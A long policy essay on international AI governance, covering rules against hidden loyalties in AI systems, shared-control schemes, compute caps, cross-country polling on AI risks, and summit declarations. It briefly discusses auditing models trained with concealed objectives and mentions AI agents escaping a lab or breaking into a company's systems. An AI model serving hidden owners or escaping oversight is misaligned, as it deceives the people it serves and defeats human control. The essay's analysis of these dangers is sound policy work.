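A rule against hidden loyalties might appeal to rival governments because it does not mention democracy. It would ban building AI systems that secretly serve a person or organisation other than the one they claim to serve. Any government that buys foreign AI could fall victim to such a system. During the Cold War, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and read its customers' messages. An AI system that advised ministers could be far more useful to its hidden owner than those machines were.

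The same history is a reason for doubt, because intelligence agencies might sign the rule and break it, so buyers would need a way to check. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A ministry that bought access to a foreign model over the internet would be in the fourth team's position, and few companies would give a foreign government their weights to inspect.

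Inspectors would also have to distinguish deliberate loyalty from accidental bias. The United Nations panel cites a study across 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. State media may have shaped the models' training data without any developer intending it. American and Chinese officials could each call such a bias in the other country's models a hidden loyalty. The rule would work better if it covered only instructions that developers install on purpose and required developers to disclose whose orders the system follows.

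Even a perfect rule against hidden loyalties in AI systems would allow a ruler to make the army's AI obey only him, as long as he did so openly.

Requiring several parties to share control of the most powerful systems would deal with this case better. Nuclear forces already require two people to act together to launch a missile. An AI company could similarly need approval from a regulator and an outside auditor before it changed whom its strongest model obeys. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems, and that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier so that no small group controls most of it.

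Diplomats could agree to require three approvals, but they would struggle to agree on what makes each one independent. In China, the company, the regulator and the auditor would all answer to the Party. In the United States, a president may be able to dismiss the regulator. Governments could not define independence properly without judging each other's political systems, which the rule was meant to avoid. A weaker version could still stop a rogue engineer, executive or colonel from taking charge, which neither government wants.

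Scher and colleagues propose much more intrusive international control. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They argue that this would prevent the extreme concentration of power that superintelligence might bring. They accept that governments could abuse the monitoring and suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

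The plan would also put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of its executive council. Inside each country, officials who approved every large training run could refuse permission to an opposition group or an unfriendly newspaper. A halt might therefore stop a chief executive from gaining unrivalled power but give existing rulers another means of control. Small countries would have good reason to demand seats on the council.

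Most armed forces require soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and governments could require the same of military AI. An AI system that would not fire on a parliament would preserve some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. Commanders may fear that it would also refuse lawful orders in battle, and the Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over limits in the company's model. The UN dialogue cannot take up this proposal while its mandate excludes military AI. Its members could still discuss hidden loyalties in civilian systems when they meet in New York in May 2027, since accountability and human oversight are already among their topics.

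## Do people in different countries fear the same AI risks?

People in most countries worry about similar things: losing jobs, false information, criminals misusing AI and humans losing control of it. They differ more in how worried they are, and people in rich countries usually worry more than people in poorer ones. They also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. In most countries polled in 2025, only a minority trusted the United States or China to do it.

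### How worried are people?

Two large surveys published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other. The polling company Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between February and May, and Americans separately, and found that far more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited. In the typical high-income country, 40% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 14% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026). In the typical middle-income country, the figures were 31% and 13%.

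The wording of the questions probably explains much of the contradiction. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and many do. "Excited" is also a stronger word than "positive". A nurse might save an hour of paperwork a day with AI but doubt that her hospital will keep as many nurses. She might tell one pollster that she feels positive about AI and another that she is more concerned than excited.

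Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans to see how much the wording matters. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. The share of negative answers varied between surveys but was always larger than the share of positive ones. However, Americans are unusually gloomy about AI, and in countries where opinion is more evenly balanced, a change of wording could reverse the result. It is therefore safer to compare countries within one survey than across different surveys.

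In each of the main surveys, people in rich countries worry more about AI, especially in the West. Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). The British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, British and Germans, while Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026).

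Part of this gap may come from who answers the questions. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and that younger, better-educated and better-paid people trusted AI more. In poor countries, online surveys reach these people most easily, so the results may overstate how much the population as a whole trusts AI.

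An older poll found the opposite. In 2021, Gallup, working for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% said help and 28% said harm, with distrust concentrated in low-income regions. Gallup interviews many people in poor countries face to face, so it reaches people who are rarely online. The poll also predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

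### Which dangers do people name?

People in one country can be more optimistic about AI than people in another and still rank its dangers in the same order. Suppose 60% of people in one country fear that AI will destroy jobs and 40% fear forged news, while in another the figures are 30% and 20%. Each fear is half as common in the second country, but job loss ranks first in both.

Pew found that in the typical high-income country, 55% of people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 35% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor. In the typical middle-income country, 36% expected fewer jobs and 22% a wider gap. In both groups, more people expected fewer jobs than a wider gap, but two questions are too few to show how people rank AI risks.

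The Melbourne survey covers more dangers, and its researchers reached a similar conclusion. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 79% of people were concerned about harm from AI, and that people across the 47 countries held similar views of the risks. This suggests that people who trust AI more fear broadly similar things from it. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), so it predates the most capable hacking models.

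The table pairs each of six dangers with the closest question pollsters asked. The results cannot be used to rank the dangers, because the surveys asked different questions in different countries.

| Danger | What pollsters recorded | Result | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Whether AI will mean fewer or more jobs | More people expect fewer jobs in 34 of 37 countries (Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026)) | How many jobs, and whose |
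| Disinformation | Worry about AI manipulating elections | 64% across 47 countries (Melbourne Business School) | Who is doing the manipulating |
| Loss of control | Fear of humans losing control of advanced AI | Among the commonest fears in 15 countries (GZERO Media) | Whether people picture a system that resists or one that nobody supervises |
| Weapons | Fear of misuse by "bad actors" | Among the commonest fears in 15 countries (GZERO Media) | Whether the bad actor is a terrorist or a fraudster |
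| Cyberattack | Concern about cybersecurity | One of the harms that worry people across 47 countries (Melbourne Business School) | Whether the attacker is a criminal or a state |
| Surveillance | Concern about loss of privacy | One of the harms that worry people across 47 countries (Melbourne Business School) | Whether a company or the police hold the data |

Job loss is the AI risk that pollsters have compared most carefully across countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that 76% of Australians and South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 71% of Americans and 46% of Singaporeans. Singapore is as rich as any of these countries, so wealth does not fully explain the fear of job loss.

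People in poorer countries are also more likely to have no view. In the typical middle-income country, 34% were unsure how AI would affect jobs, compared with 22% in the typical high-income country. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting fewer jobs would be roughly 55% in the middle-income country and 71% in the high-income one, so the gap would shrink only from 19 points to about 16. In around half the countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Worry might spread as more people learn about AI, but better-informed people also tend to be richer and better educated, which could explain their answers.

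The Public First poll is the best evidence that ordinary people share the fear of losing control of AI. Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. GZERO Media reported the results on 22 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that break-in can't have caused their fear. It may have come from films as much as from news about hacking models.

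The commercial pollster Morning Consult reached a less dramatic result. Its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks misinformation, job losses and data privacy as the top concerns, and finds less widespread concern about "existential risks to the economy and human civilization". People could hold both views. For example, someone might fear that a bank's AI will refuse her a loan and that no employee will be able to overrule it, but not expect civilisation to end.

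Concern depends on how likely people think a harm is as well as how bad it would be. An office worker who sees colleagues replaced may worry about his job every day and rarely think about an engineered pandemic, even though he would agree that a pandemic would be far worse. A low public ranking for weapons or extinction would therefore not mean that people think governments are wrong to prepare for them.

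Publics and governments differ more clearly on disinformation. In 2022 Pew asked people in 19 mostly rich countries about threats to their country, without mentioning AI. In the typical country, 70% called the spread of false information online a major threat, and 67% said the same of cyberattacks from other countries. Governments, by contrast, name cyberattacks far more readily than disinformation. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that in a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were more pessimistic than people in most of the others about AI's effect on online disinformation, even though their government has closed offices that tracked foreign disinformation.

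### What can surveys show about China?

Pew did not survey China in 2026, and the Public First poll did not cover it either. Foreign pollsters must work through a licensed Chinese firm there, and the authorities must approve surveys on social questions.

In a 2024 survey by Ipsos, a French polling company, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online and warns that its samples there are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. This may account for some of the gap, but the gap is too large to be only an effect of sampling.

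Chinese respondents may also give safe answers on political subjects. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in a 2024 study using a list experiment. In this method, researchers give one randomly chosen group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the Communist Party. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on the sensitive one. If the groups average 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the extra statement. When asked directly, more than 90% of people supported the Party, compared with an estimated 50% to 70% in the list experiment.

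Chinese office workers can probably say honestly in a survey that they fear losing their jobs to AI, because officials discuss the same problem. They have more reason to be careful when asked whether the police will misuse face recognition, or whether they trust the government to regulate AI. Surveys in China are therefore least reliable on the dangers that cause the most dispute between governments.

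In 2023, after Western researchers published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, a Beijing research centre polled more than 500 people. The centre was led by Yi Zeng, who later became China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. About nine in ten respondents supported ethics and safety rules for large models used in services to the public. The poll was small and not representative, and people readily support rules when nobody mentions the drawbacks. Still, it gives no sign that Chinese people who like AI want it unregulated.

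### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

People who fear the same danger may still refuse joint rules if they distrust whoever would enforce them. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the typical country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which probably raised its score.

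People's trust in their own governments varied much more. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 22% of Greeks did. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments on this, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data. In the United States, 67% of adults distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust companies to manage it responsibly, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 adults reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

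Pew also found that trust in a foreign power to regulate AI tends to follow general opinion of that power, which has since moved sharply. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) found more confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. Michigan Public (2026) reports that China was more popular than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories and less popular in only six, and attributes this partly to tensions between the Trump administration and American allies. The lead that the United States held over China in 2025 on trust to regulate AI may therefore have shrunk or disappeared, for reasons unrelated to China's AI rules.

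Public First's poll is a reason not to assume that China has gained trust on AI. In 11 of the 15 countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, yet it was not the most trusted country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. South China Morning Post's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports the same contrast. Someone might enjoy Chinese television and drive a Chinese car but still not want a Chinese agency deciding which AI models are safe.

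Most people want international rules. Gillespie and colleagues found that 76% expected international laws on AI, 69% expected national government regulation and 71% expected governments and industry to regulate it together. Respondents could support more than one approach. But it is easier to support international law in general than to accept a particular regulator. A Brazilian who wanted independent tests of the strongest models might doubt the results if an American or Chinese agency ran them. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by those two countries, whose regulators people abroad trusted least in 2025. People trust the EU more, but it has few of the leading AI companies, so it would depend on foreign firms for much of what it needed to inspect.

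### Do publics divide as governments do?

Disputes between governments often follow alliances and political systems, but public opinion divides differently. The clearest difference between publics is in how hopeful they are about AI, and it mostly follows national wealth. Ipsos finds that Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are all more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere, although their governments have taken quite different positions on international rules.

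The mismatch between public opinion and government policy is greatest in the United States. Americans are among the people most worried about AI, while their government opposes international regulation more firmly than most. Their worry does not imply support for a world regulator, since most Americans do not trust even their own government to regulate AI. In many developing countries, public opinion and government policy are closer. Indian officials, for example, care most about access to AI, and Indians are among the most optimistic about what it will do for society.

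Ordinary people worry about several things that official lists of catastrophic risks often omit, most obviously job loss. China's framework covers it, but the American, Californian and European lists deal with sudden or extreme harm and leave it out. A government that went to a summit to discuss pathogens and rogue agents would have little to tell voters who mainly feared unemployment.

Governments readily condemn biological weapons, but pollsters usually cover them only in general questions about misuse. Officials therefore seem to have reached agreement with little pressure from the public.

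In the Melbourne study, 87% of people wanted laws and fact-checking to combat AI-generated misinformation. They may not all support the same joint rule, however, because people, like governments, may blame different culprits. A Hungarian who distrusts her government may want protection from official propaganda, while her neighbour wants protection from foreign agents.

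## Does agreement shrink when catastrophe is defined more broadly?

Governments still agree on declarations when catastrophe is defined broadly, but their agreement on rules and conduct shrinks quickly. They can put many subjects into one declaration without losing signatures, as long as they ask little of each other. The AI summit declaration signed in Delhi in February 2026 was one of the broadest so far, and it had more signatories than any earlier one. Governments drop out when a text would require them to do something they don't want to do.

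### Four summits

All four summit declarations are voluntary. They differ in subject and in how much detail governments accepted.

| Summit | Main subjects | What signatories undertook | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier models; more briefly, human rights, fairness and privacy | To study the risks together and make their own policies | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
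| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models; innovation; inclusion | To work out when a model's risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI, for civil uses only | To pursue a "global dialogue" on governance | 58 countries at first; later 64 signatories, including organisations | No | No | Yes |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth, science, skills and secure AI | No concrete commitments | 86 countries and two organisations at first; later 91 in all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

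In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also affirmed that they must address bias, privacy and human rights, broad aims for a group that included China and Saudi Arabia. But their agenda for further work covered only frontier AI and left room for each country to take its own approach.

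Ministers were more specific six months later. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they said a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to evade human oversight or help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Twenty-five of the 28 Bletchley countries signed, as did Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, although Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

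Ten countries and the EU had signed a separate text the day before, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), in which their leaders promised to promote "democratic values". China did not sign it, but according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so the missing signature is poor evidence of what it would accept.

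In Paris, 58 countries, including China, signed a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI (*58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, The Brussels Times, 2025). A later count of 64 signatories includes the EU and the African Union Commission (*Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, HCAMag). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. British officials thought the statement was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. According to press reports cited in Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, the Americans had insisted that it leave out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. Many observers also suspected that the Americans disliked its language on diversity and inclusivity.

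A year later both countries signed the declaration in Delhi, as did China and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). Its seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and secure systems (Bhavsar, 2026, *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*). Governments also endorsed respect for national sovereignty (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). They highlighted voluntary initiatives but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

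### The change of government in Washington

The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Joe Biden but refused to sign in Paris under Donald Trump, so comparing Seoul with Paris means comparing two American governments as well as two texts. In May 2024, Biden's officials signed a statement in Seoul with "inclusivity" in its title. If the speculation about Paris is right, the same kind of language helped to put off Trump's officials nine months later.

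Paris and Delhi make a better comparison because the same parties governed in Washington and London at both summits. Both texts were broad and voluntary. The two governments refused to sign in Paris but signed in Delhi, so breadth alone cannot have been the obstacle. However, more than the wording had changed between the summits. Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit, weeks after Trump took office, to announce a new policy, telling delegates "I am not here to talk about AI safety". France also hosted while Washington was quarrelling with Europe over regulation, whereas India had no comparable rules to defend.

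The number of signatures also depends on which countries are invited. Every country represented at Bletchley joined the declaration, but Britain had invited only a small group. The Paris summit had participants from more than 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). France got roughly twice as many signatures as Britain, but from this much larger and more varied group.

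### Texts that pass without a vote

The UN General Assembly has gone furthest in winning near-universal acceptance for texts that cover many subjects. The American resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and the Chinese one on AI capacity both passed without a vote. Both are recommendations and cover only non-military AI. A government that disliked a paragraph could let the resolution pass and explain its objection afterwards, so the resolutions may have less support than they appear to.

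UNESCO's members similarly accepted a voluntary sentence against mass surveillance in 2021, including some that practise it.

Governments do not always agree more easily when a text covers only the deadliest dangers. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command did worse, even though it was narrow and dealt with an undoubted catastrophe. It set out what nuclear-armed states should do with their own weapons, and most of them voted against it.

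### Breadth, precision or cost?

The first two summits on military AI, in The Hague and Seoul, offer a rough test of whether more precise texts lose support, because their subject stayed the same. Both texts were voluntary, but China endorsed only the earlier, vaguer one. In DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the first meeting was "more about creating shared understanding", while the second was moving towards action.

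However, precision did not put off most governments at the other Seoul summit. Chile and Kenya could easily accept thresholds for frontier models because they had no leading developers to regulate. The United States and Britain did have such developers, but the ministers had not yet set any thresholds, and they were worried about weapons in the hands of non-state actors. In Paris the British government complained that the text was not precise enough.

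Governments' interests explain these cases better than the breadth or precision of the texts. A detailed promise drives away the governments that would have to change their behaviour, and the rest may even prefer it. This explanation can become circular if every refusal counts as proof that a text went against a government's interests. It is safer to judge those interests beforehand by asking which governments have the capability that the text would restrict. This test works well for the vote on nuclear command, but not for the American refusal in Paris, where the statement would have restricted very little. The Trump administration was probably protecting itself politically, by avoiding words it had campaigned against at home, rather than protecting a capability.

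Breadth can still matter because every extra demand gives governments another reason to refuse. Suppose each government has an independent 5% chance of rejecting each clause in a demanding text. About 81% of governments would sign a text with four such clauses, but only 36% would sign one with 20. If vaguer wording cut that chance to 0.5%, about 90% would sign the 20-clause text. A long, vague declaration would then attract more governments than a short, demanding one, though it would change less.

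In practice, objections are correlated, since a government that dislikes one clause on human rights will probably dislike the next. Adding subjects to an agreement can also win signatures. A country that fears being shut out of AI might accept safety tests if the same agreement promised it access to models.

### The case for a short list

The most developed argument for keeping the list short comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, which has proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the group argues that governments usually learn from failures such as aircraft accidents and financial crises, but that an extreme AI disaster might not leave them a second chance. Governments could therefore handle bias, copyright and fraud through ordinary regulation and reserve the compact for harms they could not repair. The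 2026 Safety Report similarly narrowed its scope to emerging risks.

The compact would have five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses of AI
- common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks
- an international exchange for incident reports
- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety measures before covering a developer
- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from independent overseers as well as the developer

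The insurance facility looks weakest because insurers normally set prices from past losses, and they have none for a pandemic that AI helped to cause.

The group identifies four categories of extreme risk, but its minimum safeguards target only two "ultimate dangers", according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). These are AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that leads to irreversible loss of human control. The safeguards leave out cyberattacks and mass manipulation, the two dangers on the list that governments already use against each other. GCSP's account differs, reporting that the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, wants the computing threshold to serve all four categories. Either way, governments would find an agreement covering only the two dangers easier to sign.

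Supporters of a small agreement expect it to grow. GCSP compares AI with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with practical measures and built on them. Thomas Greminger, GCSP's director, adds that states with fundamentally different world views have recently agreed on UN treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation (Greminger, 2026, *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*). Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a RUSI commentary before Delhi that putting extreme risks back on the same agenda as inclusion and economic growth would produce a watered-down text. The Delhi declaration supports his warning, since it has many signatures but lacks commitments.

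Incident reporting is a plausible first step because a government can describe an accident without limiting its own research. The proposed exchange would cover near misses, vulnerabilities and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. That is too much to begin with, because a list of weaknesses would also show others how to attack a system. Governments could start with incidents that have already affected someone outside the company, and share only the date, the type of failure, the harm and the remedy. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and deleted a hospital's records, hospitals in other countries could check their backups without learning which model was involved or how it escaped.

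American aviation has a useful precedent for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots have reported them confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons and does not punish anyone. A neutral body could do the same for AI, but the United States and China would first have to agree on one they both trust.

### Why a shared danger is not a shared remedy

Greminger says that a shared perception of a threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by 22 researchers including Yoshua Bengio, gives reasons to doubt this. It distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Governments coordinate when they state a common aim and pursue it separately, as the ministers did in Seoul. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they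 jointly tested a model.

Two rivals can coordinate without revealing anything, but collaboration carries four risks:

- the joint research may make AI more capable everywhere
- it may help the rival to catch up
- it may expose secrets
- it may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way into shared software

In a joint test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the testers need to find out the most the model can do, which takes skill in prompting it. The researchers note that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Testers who shared a new technique like this would be teaching their rival how to get more out of its own models. Anyone trying to build a model that could design pathogens could also use the test to measure progress.

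Joint testing tends to be harder where governments agree more about the danger. They agree most about biological weapons, where joint tests are especially sensitive. Joint tests for false or biased content would reveal far fewer secrets and pose little risk to national security, but Chinese and American officials would argue over which answers were false.

The researchers think rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on common infrastructure or tests of models. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The Open Skies Treaty shows how to limit what a check reveals. Its members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution, so each government knew beforehand what the others could see.

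Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a government that helped design the checking system could plant a flaw to fake compliance later. The researchers suggest developing such systems openly and paying people to find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are safer because they mostly record what both sides already know, although governments may bend them to favour their own companies.

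The researchers based this ranking on their judgement of the risks and did not compare the benefits. Joint tests for biological weapons could be worth some leakage if they prevented an epidemic. A government can also sometimes share a remedy without collaborating. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because it was safer if both sides had them. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how to build a better bomb. A method for spotting AI agents that exceed their permissions might be a modern equivalent, and the researchers think rivals could compare monitoring systems more safely than they could compare the models themselves.

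### What a short list leaves out

A list that needs every government's consent will tend to omit harms that governments commit. None of the four official lists compared earlier includes power concentration, and neither does the compact's. Yet the group's best argument for a short list, that societies cannot recover from some harms, applies equally to a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. The group could defend the omission by arguing that this outcome is unlikely or that states would not sign a list that included it, but not by arguing that societies could recover from it.

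The Genocide Convention of 1948 shows how long such an omission can last. An earlier draft protected political groups, but delegates dropped them after objections from the Soviet Union and several other governments. More than 150 states eventually joined the convention, which supports the case for compromise. But its definition still doesn't cover a government that exterminates its political opponents for their politics alone. Other laws now forbid such killings, but the states that were content with the narrower definition had no reason to reopen it.

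Critics can also object that the strongest states would decide which dangers count. According to Founding Fuel, the group acknowledges that countries perceive risk differently depending on how far they have developed and adopted AI. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, so their governments would expect to write the rules. But their companies would also bear most of the burden.

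The Strategic Foresight Group wants to give other countries leverage through "demand-side governance", in which governments that buy AI set safety conditions for any system used in their markets. According to ICT4Peace, speakers at the launch of the group's report suggested that countries could also bargain with their minerals. A large market such as India or Brazil might succeed, especially if several acted together. If a small country demanded costly tests, the developer could stop selling there, and the country's hospitals and schools would lose more than the company would.

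Many poorer countries would also object that the compact puts access and inequality last. Many people hoped the Delhi summit would stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A South African minister might reasonably ask why her country should help enforce rules for models it could neither build nor afford.

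The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with a similar question through a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Nearly every state joined, though many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise. A compact on AI could promise affordable access to tested models. This would lengthen the list but give poorer countries a reason to sign.

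### Splitting a disputed category

Governments can agree on a small part of a disputed subject. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but left armies free to use lasers for aiming and for damaging equipment. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban because the weapon was repellent and they could do without it.

Forged emergency warnings could similarly fall within the dispute over disinformation. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent phone alerts about an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction came 38 minutes later. An attacker could send such an alert deliberately and use AI to imitate the officials whom residents and broadcasters would call to confirm it. If residents then fled a city in a nuclear-armed country, a rival might think the country was evacuating the city before launching an attack.

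This danger meets the four conditions for agreement fairly well. Governments have little reason to forge each other's warnings in peacetime, although an army might want to in a war. A panic would not spread as widely as a pathogen, but a war caused by the panic could. Diplomats could describe the danger without accusing a state, since a criminal or a prankster might also forge a warning.

The remedy would favour neither side. Each country's emergency agency could attach a digital signature to its messages, using a secret key that only it held. Phones and broadcasters would check the signature with a matching public key. A forger who could imitate an official's voice perfectly still could not produce the signature. Engineers already understand the method, so rivals could agree on a common protocol without revealing secrets.

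The agreement would not settle most of the dispute. A signature proves who sent a warning but not that it is true, so a government could sign a false warning to clear the streets before a protest. Chinese and European officials would still disagree about exiles, foreign broadcasters and political speech. Governments might also cite the small agreement as proof that they had dealt with disinformation. Diplomats could make that claim harder to defend by naming the agreement after forged warnings.
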